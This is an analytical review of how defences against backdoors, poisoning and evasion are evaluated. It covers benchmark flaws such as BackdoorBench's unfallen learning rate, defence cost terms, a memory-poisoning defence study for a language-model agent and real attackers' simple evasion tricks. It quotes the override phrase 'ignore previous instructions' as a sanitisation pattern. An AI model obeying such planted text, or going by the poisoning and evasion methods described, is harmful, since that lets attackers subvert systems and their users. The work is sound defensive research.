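The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. It usually falls during training, because smaller steps near the end make the model more accurate. BackdoorBench lowers it for most of its sixteen attacks. For three of them (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the rate is set to fall after 100, 200, 300 and 400 passes through the training data, but training stops after 100, so it never does. BackdoorBench kept this schedule from the attacks' inventors, who trained for 600 to 1,000 passes, but shortened the runs.

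To see what difference this makes, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of BadNets and WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, and changed nothing else. They wrote down their predictions before running the swapped versions. The table gives the twin's accuracy before any defence and its loss under three defences, averaged over eleven runs, where a negative loss means accuracy rose.

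| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (original) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | falls | 94.18% | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| BadNets | falls (original) | 93.71% | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 | −2.08 |

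All three defences appear to improve a model that never had a backdoor when the original WaNet schedule is used, but harm it with the other schedule. The effect also reverses for BadNets, but in the opposite direction. In 131 of the 132 combinations of run and defence, the accuracy change had the sign expected from the schedule.

The reason is that fine-tuning takes these models to roughly the same accuracy wherever they start. In the five runs that compared this directly, the four kinds of twin were about three points apart before fine-tuning and between 93.45% and 93.67% after it. The loss is therefore roughly the starting accuracy minus 93.5%, and a model that starts at 91.5% "gains" two points. The original WaNet twin gained about 1.5 of its 2 points in the first five passes, before the learning rate used for fine-tuning had fallen noticeably, so the falling learning rate doesn't account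 for all of the gain.

Anyone who receives such a model and fine-tunes it does gain accuracy. But it would be a mistake to credit that gain to removing the backdoor, or to compare it with results for properly trained models. On the backdoored WaNet models, the three defences raised accuracy by an average of 3.07 points with the original schedule, but by only 0.25 points with the corrected one, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

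The effect also appears in BackdoorBox, a separate collection of attacks and defences with its own code. BackdoorBox normally trains its WaNet models for 200 passes and lowers the learning rate at passes 150 and 180. Xu and colleagues cut the run to 100 passes and either kept those settings, so that the rate never fell, or moved the reductions to passes 50 and 75. The under-trained twin had an accuracy of 82.83% and gained 6.10 points from BackdoorBox's standard fine-tuning. The other twin had an accuracy of 91.44%, which fine-tuning did not change. Pruning without retraining lowered accuracy under both schedules, which supports the view that the gains come from extra training. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the under-trained backdoored models by 8.24 points without removing the backdoor from any of them, so a rise in accuracy does not show that a defence has worked.

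Correcting the schedule does not remove every false gain, because an attack can also lower a model's accuracy directly. With 10% of the training images poisoned, an attack called SIG left properly trained models at 84.58%, against 93.83% for their twins. Fine-tuning raised the backdoored models by 6.16 points and left the twins almost unchanged. (The SIG trigger also affects clean models, so most of these twins failed the 5% test and the comparison is only a rough one.)

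The false gains carried over to a different network, VGG19-BN, but the convergence to a common accuracy of about 93.5% did not. Fine-tuning again improved the under-trained twins and harmed the well-trained ones, and it left the two groups 1.3 points apart.

### False gains in published papers

One of the researchers read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a backdoor defence, to see whether anyone had been misled. Thirteen reused the benchmark's models, and at least seven of those reported accuracy gains on the under-trained models without comment. Two papers used these gains to claim that their defence protects a model without reducing its accuracy.

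One of the two papers proposes TSBD, whose average accuracy over eight attacks was 91.70%, compared with 91.34% for the undefended models. Excluding the two under-trained models lowers TSBD's average to 91.21% and raises the undefended average to 91.46%, so TSBD is then less accurate than no defence.

The other, CGD, reported that it improved accuracy on WaNet by 3.4%. When Xu and colleagues ran its code, accuracy rose by 3.69 points in the backdoored WaNet models and by 2.43 points, about two thirds as much, in their twins. With the corrected schedule, the twins lost 0.41 points.

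Two papers out of 48 is a small share, and both defences have other evidence in their favour. One person judged all the papers, and nobody repeated the reading.

### What the clip in DER hides

A negative accuracy loss ought to make a reader suspicious, but DER never shows one because it clips any rise in accuracy to zero. In BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 results, DER clipped a rise in 13 of 15 pairings of an under-trained model with one of five common defences, and in none of 25 pairings with a healthy model.

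The clip therefore hides both the symptom of a bad baseline and differences between defences. On the original WaNet models, fine-tuning, SAU and I-BAU raised accuracy by an average of 3.14, 1.68 and 0.96 points respectively. (SAU and I-BAU both search for small changes to an image that act like a trigger, and train the model to ignore them.) DER counts all three gains as zero loss. On twins with the corrected schedule, accuracy falls by 0.51 points with fine-tuning, 2.61 with SAU and 2.76 with I-BAU. SAU and I-BAU therefore do about five times as much damage as fine-tuning to these better-trained models.

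Removing the clip would make DER a worse measure, because the average gain of 3.07 points on WaNet would then add about 1.5 points to the score on its 0 to 100 scale, crediting the defences for the bad baseline. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the loss against a fixed reference, the accuracy of a clean model trained with the benchmark's standard recipe. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on WaNet, this gives an average loss of 0.59 points with the original schedule and 0.77 with the corrected one, so the schedule no longer matters much.

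The fixed reference also has a drawback, because it counts harm done by the attack as damage from the defence. On BadNets, the average loss by this measure is 3.03 points, but about two of those were lost before the defence ran. An operator who already has a backdoored model can't recover them by not using the defence.

Using a fixed reference for accuracy loss has little effect on rankings. Within one attack, every defence starts from the same backdoored model, so changing the starting accuracy changes every loss by the same amount. When the researchers recalculated DER this way for eight defences over nine attacks, none of the 28 pairs changed order. Among the twelve defences whose average DERs appeared earlier, only those with nearly equal scores changed places. Neural Cleanse fell from fifth to seventh and NAD rose from seventh to fifth, with scores less than half a point apart, and the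 bottom two swapped places.

Correcting the WaNet schedule itself reversed the order of 3 of the 28 pairs of defences, moving fine-pruning from fifth to third, but none of these differences was consistent from run to run. A bad schedule can change the ranking more through the mitigation term. When BadNets models were under-trained, fine-tuning fell from third to last of the eight defences on DER, entirely because it removed less of the backdoor.

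So the accuracy column is fairly reliable for comparing two defences against the same attack, but not for claiming that a defence improves accuracy or that removing one backdoor loses less accuracy than removing another.

### How much each defence harms a clean model

The next table covers BadNets with its original schedule. Each row averages the runs in which the defence removed the backdoor. That was all eleven runs for every defence except Neural Cleanse, which removed it in eight.

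| Defence | Reported loss | Twin's loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Every defence lowers the clean twin's accuracy. Fine-pruning appears to improve the attacked model slightly, but it lowers the clean twin's accuracy by about one percentage point. SAU lowers the twin's accuracy by nearly twice the loss the benchmark reports. Every defence also lowered the twin's accuracy for four other attacks with well-trained models.

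A small accuracy loss does not by itself make a defence worth using. On those four attacks, the three defences in the table that reduced accuracy the least (fine-tuning, NAD and fine-pruning) removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 attempts.

ABL is a special case because it makes the model unlearn the training examples that were easiest to learn, on the assumption that these are the poisoned ones. In clean data, the easiest examples are ordinary images. Across seven attacks, ABL lowered the accuracy of 41 of 50 twins by more than 20 points. Xu and colleagues record this as a failure of the defence and leave it out of their averages.

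Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if its detector finds a trigger, which is meant to avoid harming clean models. On BadNets, the detector raised a false alarm on 5 of the 11 clean twins, and the resulting repairs lowered accuracy by an average of 2.71 points. In a separate experiment with their own code, the researchers forced the repair on clean models and accuracy fell by 3.40 points, compared with 0.78 on backdoored ones. Their explanation is that a backdoored model has a small, real trigger that can be unlearned with little damage, while on a clean model the search produces a large artificial pattern, and unlearning that does more harm.

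The figure for ANP is too favourable. A threshold determines how many neurons ANP switches off. BackdoorBench tries many thresholds, discards those that reduce the model's accuracy by more than a tenth, and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate on the test set. A real operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure that rate. On a clean model the rate is just noise, so this rule often picks a threshold that switches off hardly anything and does the clean twin little harm.

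Xu and colleagues therefore tried a rule that does not use the attack success rate and switches off as many neurons as the accuracy limit allows. With this rule, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points on BadNets and from 1.78 to 6.79 on WaNet. They had predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point on BadNets.

The losses in the new figures are large partly because the limit is generous and the rule always uses as much of it as it can. A stricter limit of two points, used in the researchers' own set-up, kept ANP's reported loss to 2.0 points, but ANP then removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models.

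The accuracy loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On models with no backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data, 2.17 points with 5%, and 0.28 points with all of it. The published losses for five well-known defences range from about 0.2 to 3.6 points, and differences in the amount of clean data can alone produce a range that wide. Losses from papers that used different amounts of clean data are therefore not directly comparable.

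Most operators can't train a true twin because they don't know which examples were poisoned. They can instead run the defence on any clean model trained with the same recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this substitute was typically off by 0.12 to 0.68 points, which is accurate enough to detect a false gain of two points but not to measure a loss as small as fine-tuning's 0.13. For the other four defences, it was typically off by 1.6 to 6.8 points, so an operator would have to average over several clean models.

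### Is the remainder the price of removing the backdoor?

Averaged over the seven defences other than ABL, the reported loss on BadNets is 2.34 points and the twin's loss is 1.98. The difference of 0.36 points suggests that about 15% of the reported loss comes from removing the backdoor. In the researchers' own set-up, which used a different network and less poisoning, the difference was 0.02 points out of 2.51.

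However, the remainder depends on the gap between the two models before the defence. On BadNets the twin starts 2.06 points ahead. If a defence pulls both models towards the same level, the twin loses more, and the remainder is negative even if removing the backdoor does not reduce accuracy. Comparing the two models only after the defence gives an average difference of 2.42 points, but this includes the harm the poisoning had already done.

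Xu and colleagues tried to estimate how much the starting gap contributes. They made clean models worse by either giving a few training images wrong labels or training on less data. None of these models had a backdoor, so any remainder had to come from the starting gap. Scaled up to a gap of 2.06 points, the remainder was −1.14 for wrong labels and +0.41 for less data. Correcting for the wrong-label result would raise the share due to removal from 15% to 64%, while correcting for the less-data result would lower it to −3%.

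The poisoned models behaved more like the ones trained on less data, but the researchers don't think this is enough to choose between the corrections, so they apply neither. This seems right, because the twin's loss directly measures harm to a healthy model, whichever correction is right. The damage done by removal remains unknown, so there would be no sound basis for a score meant to include only that damage.

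### When the model may not have a backdoor

The twin's loss also matters to operators who don't know whether their model has a backdoor. Suppose that somebody downloads a model and thinks there is a probability p that it has one. (This p is the chance that the model is compromised, whereas the p in the earlier loss formula was the share of inputs that are attacks.) The expected loss of accuracy from running a defence is

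(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported loss

Benchmarks report only the accuracy loss for p = 1, when the model is certain to have a backdoor. For a model with a 5% chance of a backdoor, the BadNets figures give an expected loss of 0.17 points for fine-tuning, 0.99 for fine-pruning, 2.63 for SAU and 5.61 for I-BAU. Fine-pruning has the highest DER of the eight defences on BadNets, but its expected loss at this p is nearly six times that of fine-tuning.

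For four pairs of defences, which one does less damage clearly depends on whether we use the reported loss or the twin's loss. The crossing points below follow from the averages in the previous table.

| Less damage if the model is certainly backdoored | Less damage if it is certainly clean | The order reverses below |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | NAD | p = 0.24 |
| Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | p = 0.43 |
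| I-BAU | ANP | p = 0.55 |
| SAU | NAD | p = 0.77 |

Below p = 0.24, all four pairs are in the opposite order to the benchmark's. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the schedule. Xu and colleagues looked for the reversals after their planned test failed, and no reversal held up on WaNet or on Blended, a third attack. The reversal between ANP and I-BAU also depends on ANP's unrealistic threshold. With the rule that doesn't use the attack success rate, ANP lowers a clean model's accuracy by 6.44 points, more than I-BAU's 5.70, so the reversal disappears.

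The chance that the model is clean affects the mitigation term even more. I-BAU lowers the attack success rate on BadNets by about 94 points, but only if there is a backdoor. At p = 0.05, the expected reduction is 4.7 points, which is less than the expected accuracy loss of 5.61. If a point of each counts equally, as in DER, I-BAU is worse than doing nothing whenever p is below about 6%, even though its DER on BadNets is 94.8 out of 100. It may still be worth using on a suspect model, since a backdoor may do far more harm than ordinary errors, but a DER measured on models with known backdoors isn't enough to decide that.

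### Harm that falls on a few people

Even a perfectly measured accuracy loss is an average. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 10,000 scans, 500 of them from patients with a rare condition, and a defence lowers accuracy by one point, which means 100 extra errors. If the errors are spread evenly, every group of patients loses about one point. If they all fall on the patients with the rare condition, that group loses 20 points. DER drops by 0.005 in both cases.

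Defences against poisoning could plausibly cause this kind of harm, because many of them remove unusual training examples. Poisoned examples are often unusual, but so are honest examples from small groups.

In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) tested whether several poisoning defences lead models to treat groups unequally. Some of these defences identify poisoned examples so that the defender can remove them, and others change the training method to resist poisoning. Many of the defences made models more robust but less fair between groups. Baracaldo and colleagues propose a metric for the unequal treatment that a defence introduces, and they recommend making the metric a standard part of evaluating defences.

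A composite score can include this with a simple change, replacing the average accuracy loss with the largest loss in any group. In the hospital example, the damage term would then be 20 points for the uneven defence and 1 point for the even one. The evaluator has to decide beforehand which groups to check, and the defence may harm a group that nobody thought to label. Small groups also give unreliable figures. In a group of 50 people, one changed answer moves the accuracy by two points, so the worst of many small groups may look bad by chance.

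### Harm to other protections

A defence can also make a different attack easier without reducing accuracy. According to Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary of work by a security research group in Finland and its partners, adversarial training may make a model more vulnerable to membership inference and more discriminatory. A company that uses it to protect a classifier against altered images might, without noticing, make it easier to find out whose records were in the training data.

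Such a defence can score better or worse than doing nothing, depending on which attack the score covers. Suppose that adversarial training lowers the ASR of an evasion attack by 40 points and clean accuracy by 5 points, but raises the ASR of a membership inference attack from 55% to 65%. The DER formula, applied to the evasion attack, gives ½ (0.40 − 0.05 + 1) = 0.675, above the 0.5 for doing nothing. The per-attack version of MIDPUT, applied to the membership inference attack, gives −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15, below the 0 for doing nothing.

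In *Unintended Interactions in Protecting ML Models*, Duddu, Szyller and colleagues try to predict these side effects without testing every combination. They consider seven kinds of defence, including adversarial training, outlier removal, watermarking and differential privacy, and eight risks, such as evasion, poisoning, membership inference and discriminatory behaviour. That makes 56 combinations, including those that pair a defence with the risk it was designed for.

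Duddu and colleagues start from the idea that many of these risks depend on overfitting and memorisation, which is how closely a model has fitted the particular examples it was trained on. This is influenced by factors such as the size of the training set, the number of rare examples in it and the capacity of the model. To predict a defence's side effect on another risk, they ask whether the defence increases or decreases a factor, and whether more of that factor raises or lowers the risk. The risk should rise if the defence increases a factor that makes it worse or reduces one that keeps it down. They used this method to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both.

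Two confirmed predictions are encouraging but don't show how often the method is right. The method also predicts only the direction of a change, and calculating a composite score requires the size. Different factors may push the same risk in opposite directions, in which case the evaluator still has to measure the result.

Defences can also undermine each other. Some watermarks are deliberate backdoors that let an owner recognise a stolen copy of a model, so a defence that removes backdoors may erase the watermark while leaving clean accuracy intact. Duddu and colleagues developed Def\Con, a set of checks for whether two defences conflict. It considers the stage of training at which each defence acts, whether the second overrides the first's changes, and whether the second removes a weakness that the first relies on.

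Def\Con was right for 7 of 8 combinations from earlier studies and 27 of 30 new ones. A simpler rule, which looks only at whether the defences act at different stages, was right for 4 of the 8 and 18 of the 30. An operator with one defence in place can use such checks to decide what to measure before adding another. If the existing defence is a watermark, the test of a new backdoor defence should check whether the watermark still works, and the damage term should count any loss of the watermark.

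## What belongs in the cost term?

The three-term score measured deployment cost only as a multiple of the baseline's compute. Real defences use several resources, some once and others with every prediction.

| Cost | When it arises | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training or repair | once per version of the model | GPU-hours |
| Added time | every prediction | milliseconds |
| Memory | as long as the model runs | gigabytes |
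| Tokens | every call to a language model | tokens |
| Extra models | every prediction, plus hosting | calls, gigabytes |
| Trusted clean data | once, and again when the task changes | checked examples |
| Tuning | once per version | trial runs |
| Staff time | throughout | hours |

Some of these costs overlap. A second model that checks inputs adds time, memory and tokens, so a cost term expressed in money should count the expense of running that model only once.

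Estimates of the computation needed for robust training differ widely. Raff, Benaroch and Farris say in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one. That seems high for the usual form of adversarial training. If the trainer runs a ten-step attack on each batch of images, every update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. A larger network or a longer run would add to that.

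The cost of clean data depends on who has to check it. BackdoorBench allows a defence clean data equal to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. At ten seconds an image, one person could check them in about seven hours. If they were medical scans that each took a radiologist ten minutes, the job would take more than 400 hours.

Tuning is easy to overlook because papers tend to describe the final run. If an engineer tries fifty settings and each needs two GPU-hours of retraining, the defence has used 100 GPU-hours, not just the two for the final run.

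Staff time is even harder to count. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. They found that 27% did not mention cost, and that the papers that tried to measure it often overlooked human time and expertise. They suggest estimating the hours from the code's change history, though they admit this method is imperfect.

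Quantities that are easy to count can be misleading measures of effort. In a contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The winners needed fewer queries to the detectors than the third-placed contestant (320 against 608), but they were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. Calendar time isn't a clean measure of effort either, since the winners spent part of those weeks waiting to see how their rivals did.

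### One-off costs need a volume of use

A one-off cost is in dollars and a running cost is in dollars per prediction. To add them, one has to know how many predictions the model will make:

total cost = one-off cost + cost per prediction × number of predictions

Suppose, with invented figures, that adversarial training costs an extra $2,000 and adds no cost per prediction. A filter costs $100 to install and $0.50 per 1,000 predictions.

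| Predictions | Adversarial training | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $150 |
| 1 million | $2,000 | $600 |
| 3.8 million | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 million | $2,000 | $5,100 |

The filter is cheaper than adversarial training only below 3.8 million predictions. If the owner retrains the model every quarter, adversarial training costs $8,000 a year, which raises that threshold to 15.8 million predictions in the first year.

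The compute figures for the invented defences X, Y and Z did not separate training from prediction. If X needs eight times the compute only during training, a busy service's computing bill will hardly rise, but if it needs that much for every prediction, the bill will be eight times as high.

### Robustness per unit of training cost

Another approach compares the defender's costs with the attacker's. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, proposed a measure called TRASH:

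TRASH = training time per training example ÷ expected survival time under attack

Survival time is the average time an attacker needs to make the model misclassify an input without changing that input by more than a set amount. The researchers estimate it with survival analysis, a branch of statistics used in medicine to study how long patients live. They call a model broken if its TRASH is above 1, which means that attacking the model is cheaper than training it.

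In an invented example, training on 50,000 images takes 5,000 seconds, or 0.1 seconds per image, and the attack takes 0.02 seconds per image. TRASH is then 5. Suppose a defence doubles the attack time to 0.04 seconds per image but quadruples the training time to 0.4 seconds. TRASH rises to 10, which is worse, because the defender's training time has grown by a larger factor than the attacker's time.

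Meyers and colleagues tested ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with 18 to 152 layers. They also tested several simple defences, such as adding noise to the training images and rejecting uncertain predictions. The deeper networks withstood attacks slightly longer, but mostly because an attack has to query the model repeatedly, and each query to a deeper network takes more time.

That finding points to a weakness in the measure. A model that paused for a second before each answer would get a much better TRASH without being any harder to fool, and an attacker with a copy of the model could remove the pause. The formula also doesn't reflect the amount of training data. Doubling the data roughly doubles the training bill but doesn't change the time per example. TRASH is better suited to its intended purpose of discarding hopeless models early than to ranking defences.

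Later that year, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, extended the work to hardware. They multiplied the training, prediction and attack times by the hardware's hourly price to get the cost, or by its power draw to get the energy used. If attacker and defender use the same hardware, the price cancels out and TRASH stays the same, but the defender's bill can still change a lot. For example, a GPU that costs $3 an hour and finishes in one hour is faster but more expensive overall than one that costs $0.80 an hour and takes three.

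*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports a comparison of three types of Nvidia GPU on a budget of $1,000. The newer, more powerful hardware shortened training, but spending and power use rose far more than accuracy, which improved only slightly. The thesis concludes that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, because the tests covered one network design and attacked 100 images at a time. The tests on the L4, a GPU sold for running models rather than training them, also used a defence that reduces the precision of the inputs, so the hardware may not account for all of the improvement.

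### Why a ratio is better than seconds

Running times from different papers are also hard to compare because hardware differs. Even two rented GPUs of the same type can run at different speeds, because customers of a cloud service share its capacity. Timing the defended and undefended models on the same machine and reporting the ratio of the two times addresses this problem. Here are two invented filters protecting the same classifier.

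| | Without the filter | With the filter | Added time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A, old GPU | 60 ms | 75 ms | 15 ms | 1.25× |
| Filter B, new GPU | 10 ms | 18 ms | 8 ms | 1.8× |

Filter B adds fewer milliseconds only because it ran on a faster GPU. If that GPU is six times as fast at everything, Filter A would add just 2.5 ms on it, so the ratios give the correct ranking.

A ratio still depends on the model being protected. A filter that takes 5 ms adds 50% to the running time of a classifier that takes 10 ms, but 1% to that of a language model that takes 500 ms, so it helps to report the baseline's time next to the ratio.

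For a language model that runs on another company's servers, even the ratio of times is unreliable, because the provider may limit how fast a customer can send requests. *The Price of Safety* avoids time for this reason, and avoids dollars because prices change. It instead divides the number of tokens the defence uses by the number the undefended agent uses for its own work.

### What four defences cost when nobody attacks

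*The Price of Safety* examines defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later retrieves as fact. The paper contains no attacks. A defence has to process all of an agent's traffic, most of which is harmless.

The agent read the first 150 turns of five long conversations, stored what seemed worth remembering, and then answered 255 questions. Of these, 200 had answers in the conversations and 55 were unanswerable, included to test whether the agent would decline. The study ran every condition three times, with the same language model throughout.

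Sanitisation looks for suspicious phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Provenance checking blocks text that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection uses the language model to check whether each turn looks suspicious before the agent stores anything from it. The reranker runs later and uses the model to decide whether to trust each of the ten memories retrieved for a question.

| Defence | Model calls per run | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
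|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0 | 0% | none | +0.7 points (includes zero) |
| Provenance checking | 0 | 0% | none | +0.8 points (includes zero) |
| Anomaly detection | 750 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 points (+0.4 to +9.1) |
| Reranker | 2,550 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories | +0.6 points (−2.6 to +3.8) |
| All four | 3,300 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 points (+0.1 to +9.4) |

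Accuracy here covers only the 200 answerable questions. The defences had no detectable effect on the unanswerable ones either.

The stack used as many tokens as its individual defences combined. The gap between the two defences that use a model depends on whether we count calls or tokens, since the reranker made 3.4 times as many calls as anomaly detection but used only twice as many tokens. The reranker's ten calls also come between the question and the answer, so they can keep the user waiting, and a token count doesn't measure that delay.

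The 4.7-point gain is probably not a real benefit. Anomaly detection blocked only three turns per run, but each blocked turn changed which memories the agent formed afterwards, and chance differences between sets of memories can be large. For example, provenance checking never blocked anything, yet accuracy on one conversation rose by 9 points.

Accuracy also didn't capture some of the reranker's effects. The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator and the study's author judged 50 of the withheld memories and found good reason to distrust only 2. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but losing them turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases. Such losses might cause more errors for a user with harder questions.

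An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But the reranker and its agent ran on a different language model from the baseline, and a later check attributed 2.9 of those points to the change of model. The baseline therefore has to use the same model as the system it is compared with, as well as the same hardware.

In the three-term score, 4.5% extra compute would subtract only 0.00045. Uncertainty about accuracy matters far more, because the intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either way. The study could easily have missed a real loss of two points, which would subtract 0.06, more than a hundred times as much as the extra compute. The study also tested simple versions of each defence. Provenance checking could not block anything because the conversations did not record where text came from, so its zero cost here is little evidence of its cost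 in use.

### Does the model need a defence?

A defence that uses 4.5% more tokens is worth deploying only if it prevents losses larger than the cost of those tokens. Raff and colleagues argue that a robust model is not worth its cost for most companies, because attacks on models are rare and cheaper controls are available.

They compare an ordinary model that loses to every attack with a robust one that treats attacks like any other input. This is generous to the robust model. With A for the ordinary model's accuracy, z for the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p again for the share of inputs that are attacks, their expected losses are equal when

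p × loss per successful attack × (A − z) = (1 − p) × loss per ordinary error × z

If an attack and an ordinary error do equal harm, this simplifies to z = A × p. If the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must be at least 94.05%.

The assumption of equal harm matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent loan, for instance, may cost far more than an honest mistake. The table gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting at two levels of harm, calculated from the equation.

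| Share of attacks | An attack costs as much as one error | An attack costs as much as 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 47.7 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 points | 8.6 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 points | 0.94 points |

When attacks do a lot of damage and make up 1% of inputs, even a very inaccurate robust model is worth having. So the main argument against robust models is that attacks are rarer than that.

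The extra training cost strengthens the case against a robust model, but it has to be divided by the number of predictions the model will make. Raff and colleagues instead add it directly to the losses per prediction, which mixes units. Suppose that every failure costs $1, 1% of inputs are attacks and the robust model loses 0.5 points of accuracy. The model then saves a net 0.45 cents per prediction, so it recovers an extra training cost of $45,000 after 10 million predictions. If the accuracy loss were above 0.95 points, the model would never recover that cost, however much it was used.

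They recommend controls around the model. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone gets a prediction, add handwritten rules, or retrain often enough that old attacks stop working. Against poisoning, it can cryptographically sign each training example and its label, which exposes later tampering. It can also check a random sample of predictions by hand to help estimate p. If 3,000 checks turn up no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below one in 1,000, provided the checkers would recognise an attack.

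A Chinese government tax office used facial recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters got past it with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues, who discuss the case, argue that registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been a better fix than a more robust face recogniser.

### What real attackers do

The claim that attacks are rare needs evidence, and the values of p in that paper come largely from judgement. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for sophisticated attacks in the records of a commercial phishing detector, which compares web pages with the brands they imitate. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might have been built to fool the model.

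The tricks were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. They had little in common with the gradient-based attacks in research papers. The researchers admit that nobody can prove how an attacker made a given page, but they see no reason for attackers to use harder methods when blurring a logo works.

The same paper describes how Facebook fights spam with four layers of checks. The first three look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, and the last looks at the content. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, so it is hard for them to work out what to change. Most research papers attack only a content classifier like the one in the last layer.

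The phishing sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. The simple tricks fooled the model to some degree, which shows that attackers were trying to evade it and did not need gradients to do so.

The best reply to the whole argument is that attackers use the easiest route, and the easiest route changes. Raff and colleagues accept that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route. The phishing evidence is from 2022, and anything that has since made models easier to attack would make that happen sooner. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. Access controls do little to protect antivirus software, because anyone can install it at home and take it apart.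 In one of their cases, somebody did this to the Cylance antivirus product and learned which strings to add to malware to make it look harmless. Raff and colleagues concluded that a more robust model was one of the only real options in that case.

The argument is still persuasive for an ordinary company whose model runs on its own servers. Such a company should at least find out what the cheap controls would cost before paying for a robust model, and should keep checking whether attacks remain rare.

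### Adding the missing entries to the ranking

A ranking should include entries for "no defence" and for controls outside the model, such as a sign-in page. If it lists only changes to the model, it can't show when one of these options would have been better.

Suppose that requiring users to sign in stops 80% of attacks before they reach the invented classifier, but also turns away 0.5% of honest inputs. Each honest input turned away counts as an ordinary error. The table shows the expected loss per 1,000 inputs, before running costs, based on the adaptive attack success rates for X, Y and Z and the earlier assumption that an attack does as much harm as 100 errors.

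| Share of attacks | No defence | Sign-in | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 130.4 | 70.8 | 55.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 140.0 | 72.7 | 174.9 | 154.9 | 134.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 949.5 | 234.2 | 578.7 | 919.3 | 854.5 |

Using no defence is best when attacks are very rare, and the sign-in page is best in the other two rows. A ranking of only X, Y and Z would have put Z first in the first two rows and X first in the third.

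An evaluator using DER could easily miss this. The sign-in page doesn't change the model, so attacks that get past it still succeed 90% of the time. If the evaluator counts only those attacks, the sign-in page gets a DER of 0.498, slightly worse than doing nothing. If the evaluator counts every attempt, including those stopped at sign-in, the attack success rate falls to 18% and the DER is 0.858. To compare controls inside and outside the model, the evaluator has to count attempts from the point where the attacker starts.

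Controls outside the model also need adaptive tests. If attackers learn to open accounts in bulk and the sign-in page stops only 10% of them, the page's expected loss at one attack in 1,000 rises from 72.7 to 135.7, and Z ranks slightly ahead.

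## Would the ranking survive a repeat or a change of test?

The rankings so far use a fixed number for each attack success rate (ASR), accuracy and cost. Repeating an experiment gives slightly different numbers, and moving it to another dataset or network may give very different ones. Either change can alter the ranking.

### What differs from run to run

Several things change between runs even if every setting stays the same. Training starts from different random weights and goes through the examples in a different order. The attacker poisons a different selection of images. The defender draws a different sample of clean data, and many defences make random choices of their own.

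Sometimes training produces a weak attack. Xu and colleagues trained eleven WaNet models with BackdoorBench's original settings. In three of them the trigger worked on only 37% to 75% of images, compared with 94% to 99% in the other eight. Those three had normal clean accuracy, so only a test of the trigger could reveal the problem. An evaluator who trained a single model would have had a more than one in four chance of getting a weak one. A weak attack lowers the score a defence can earn, because even a perfect defence gets a DER of only 0.68 if the ASR starts at 37%, compared with 0.99 if it starts at 98%.

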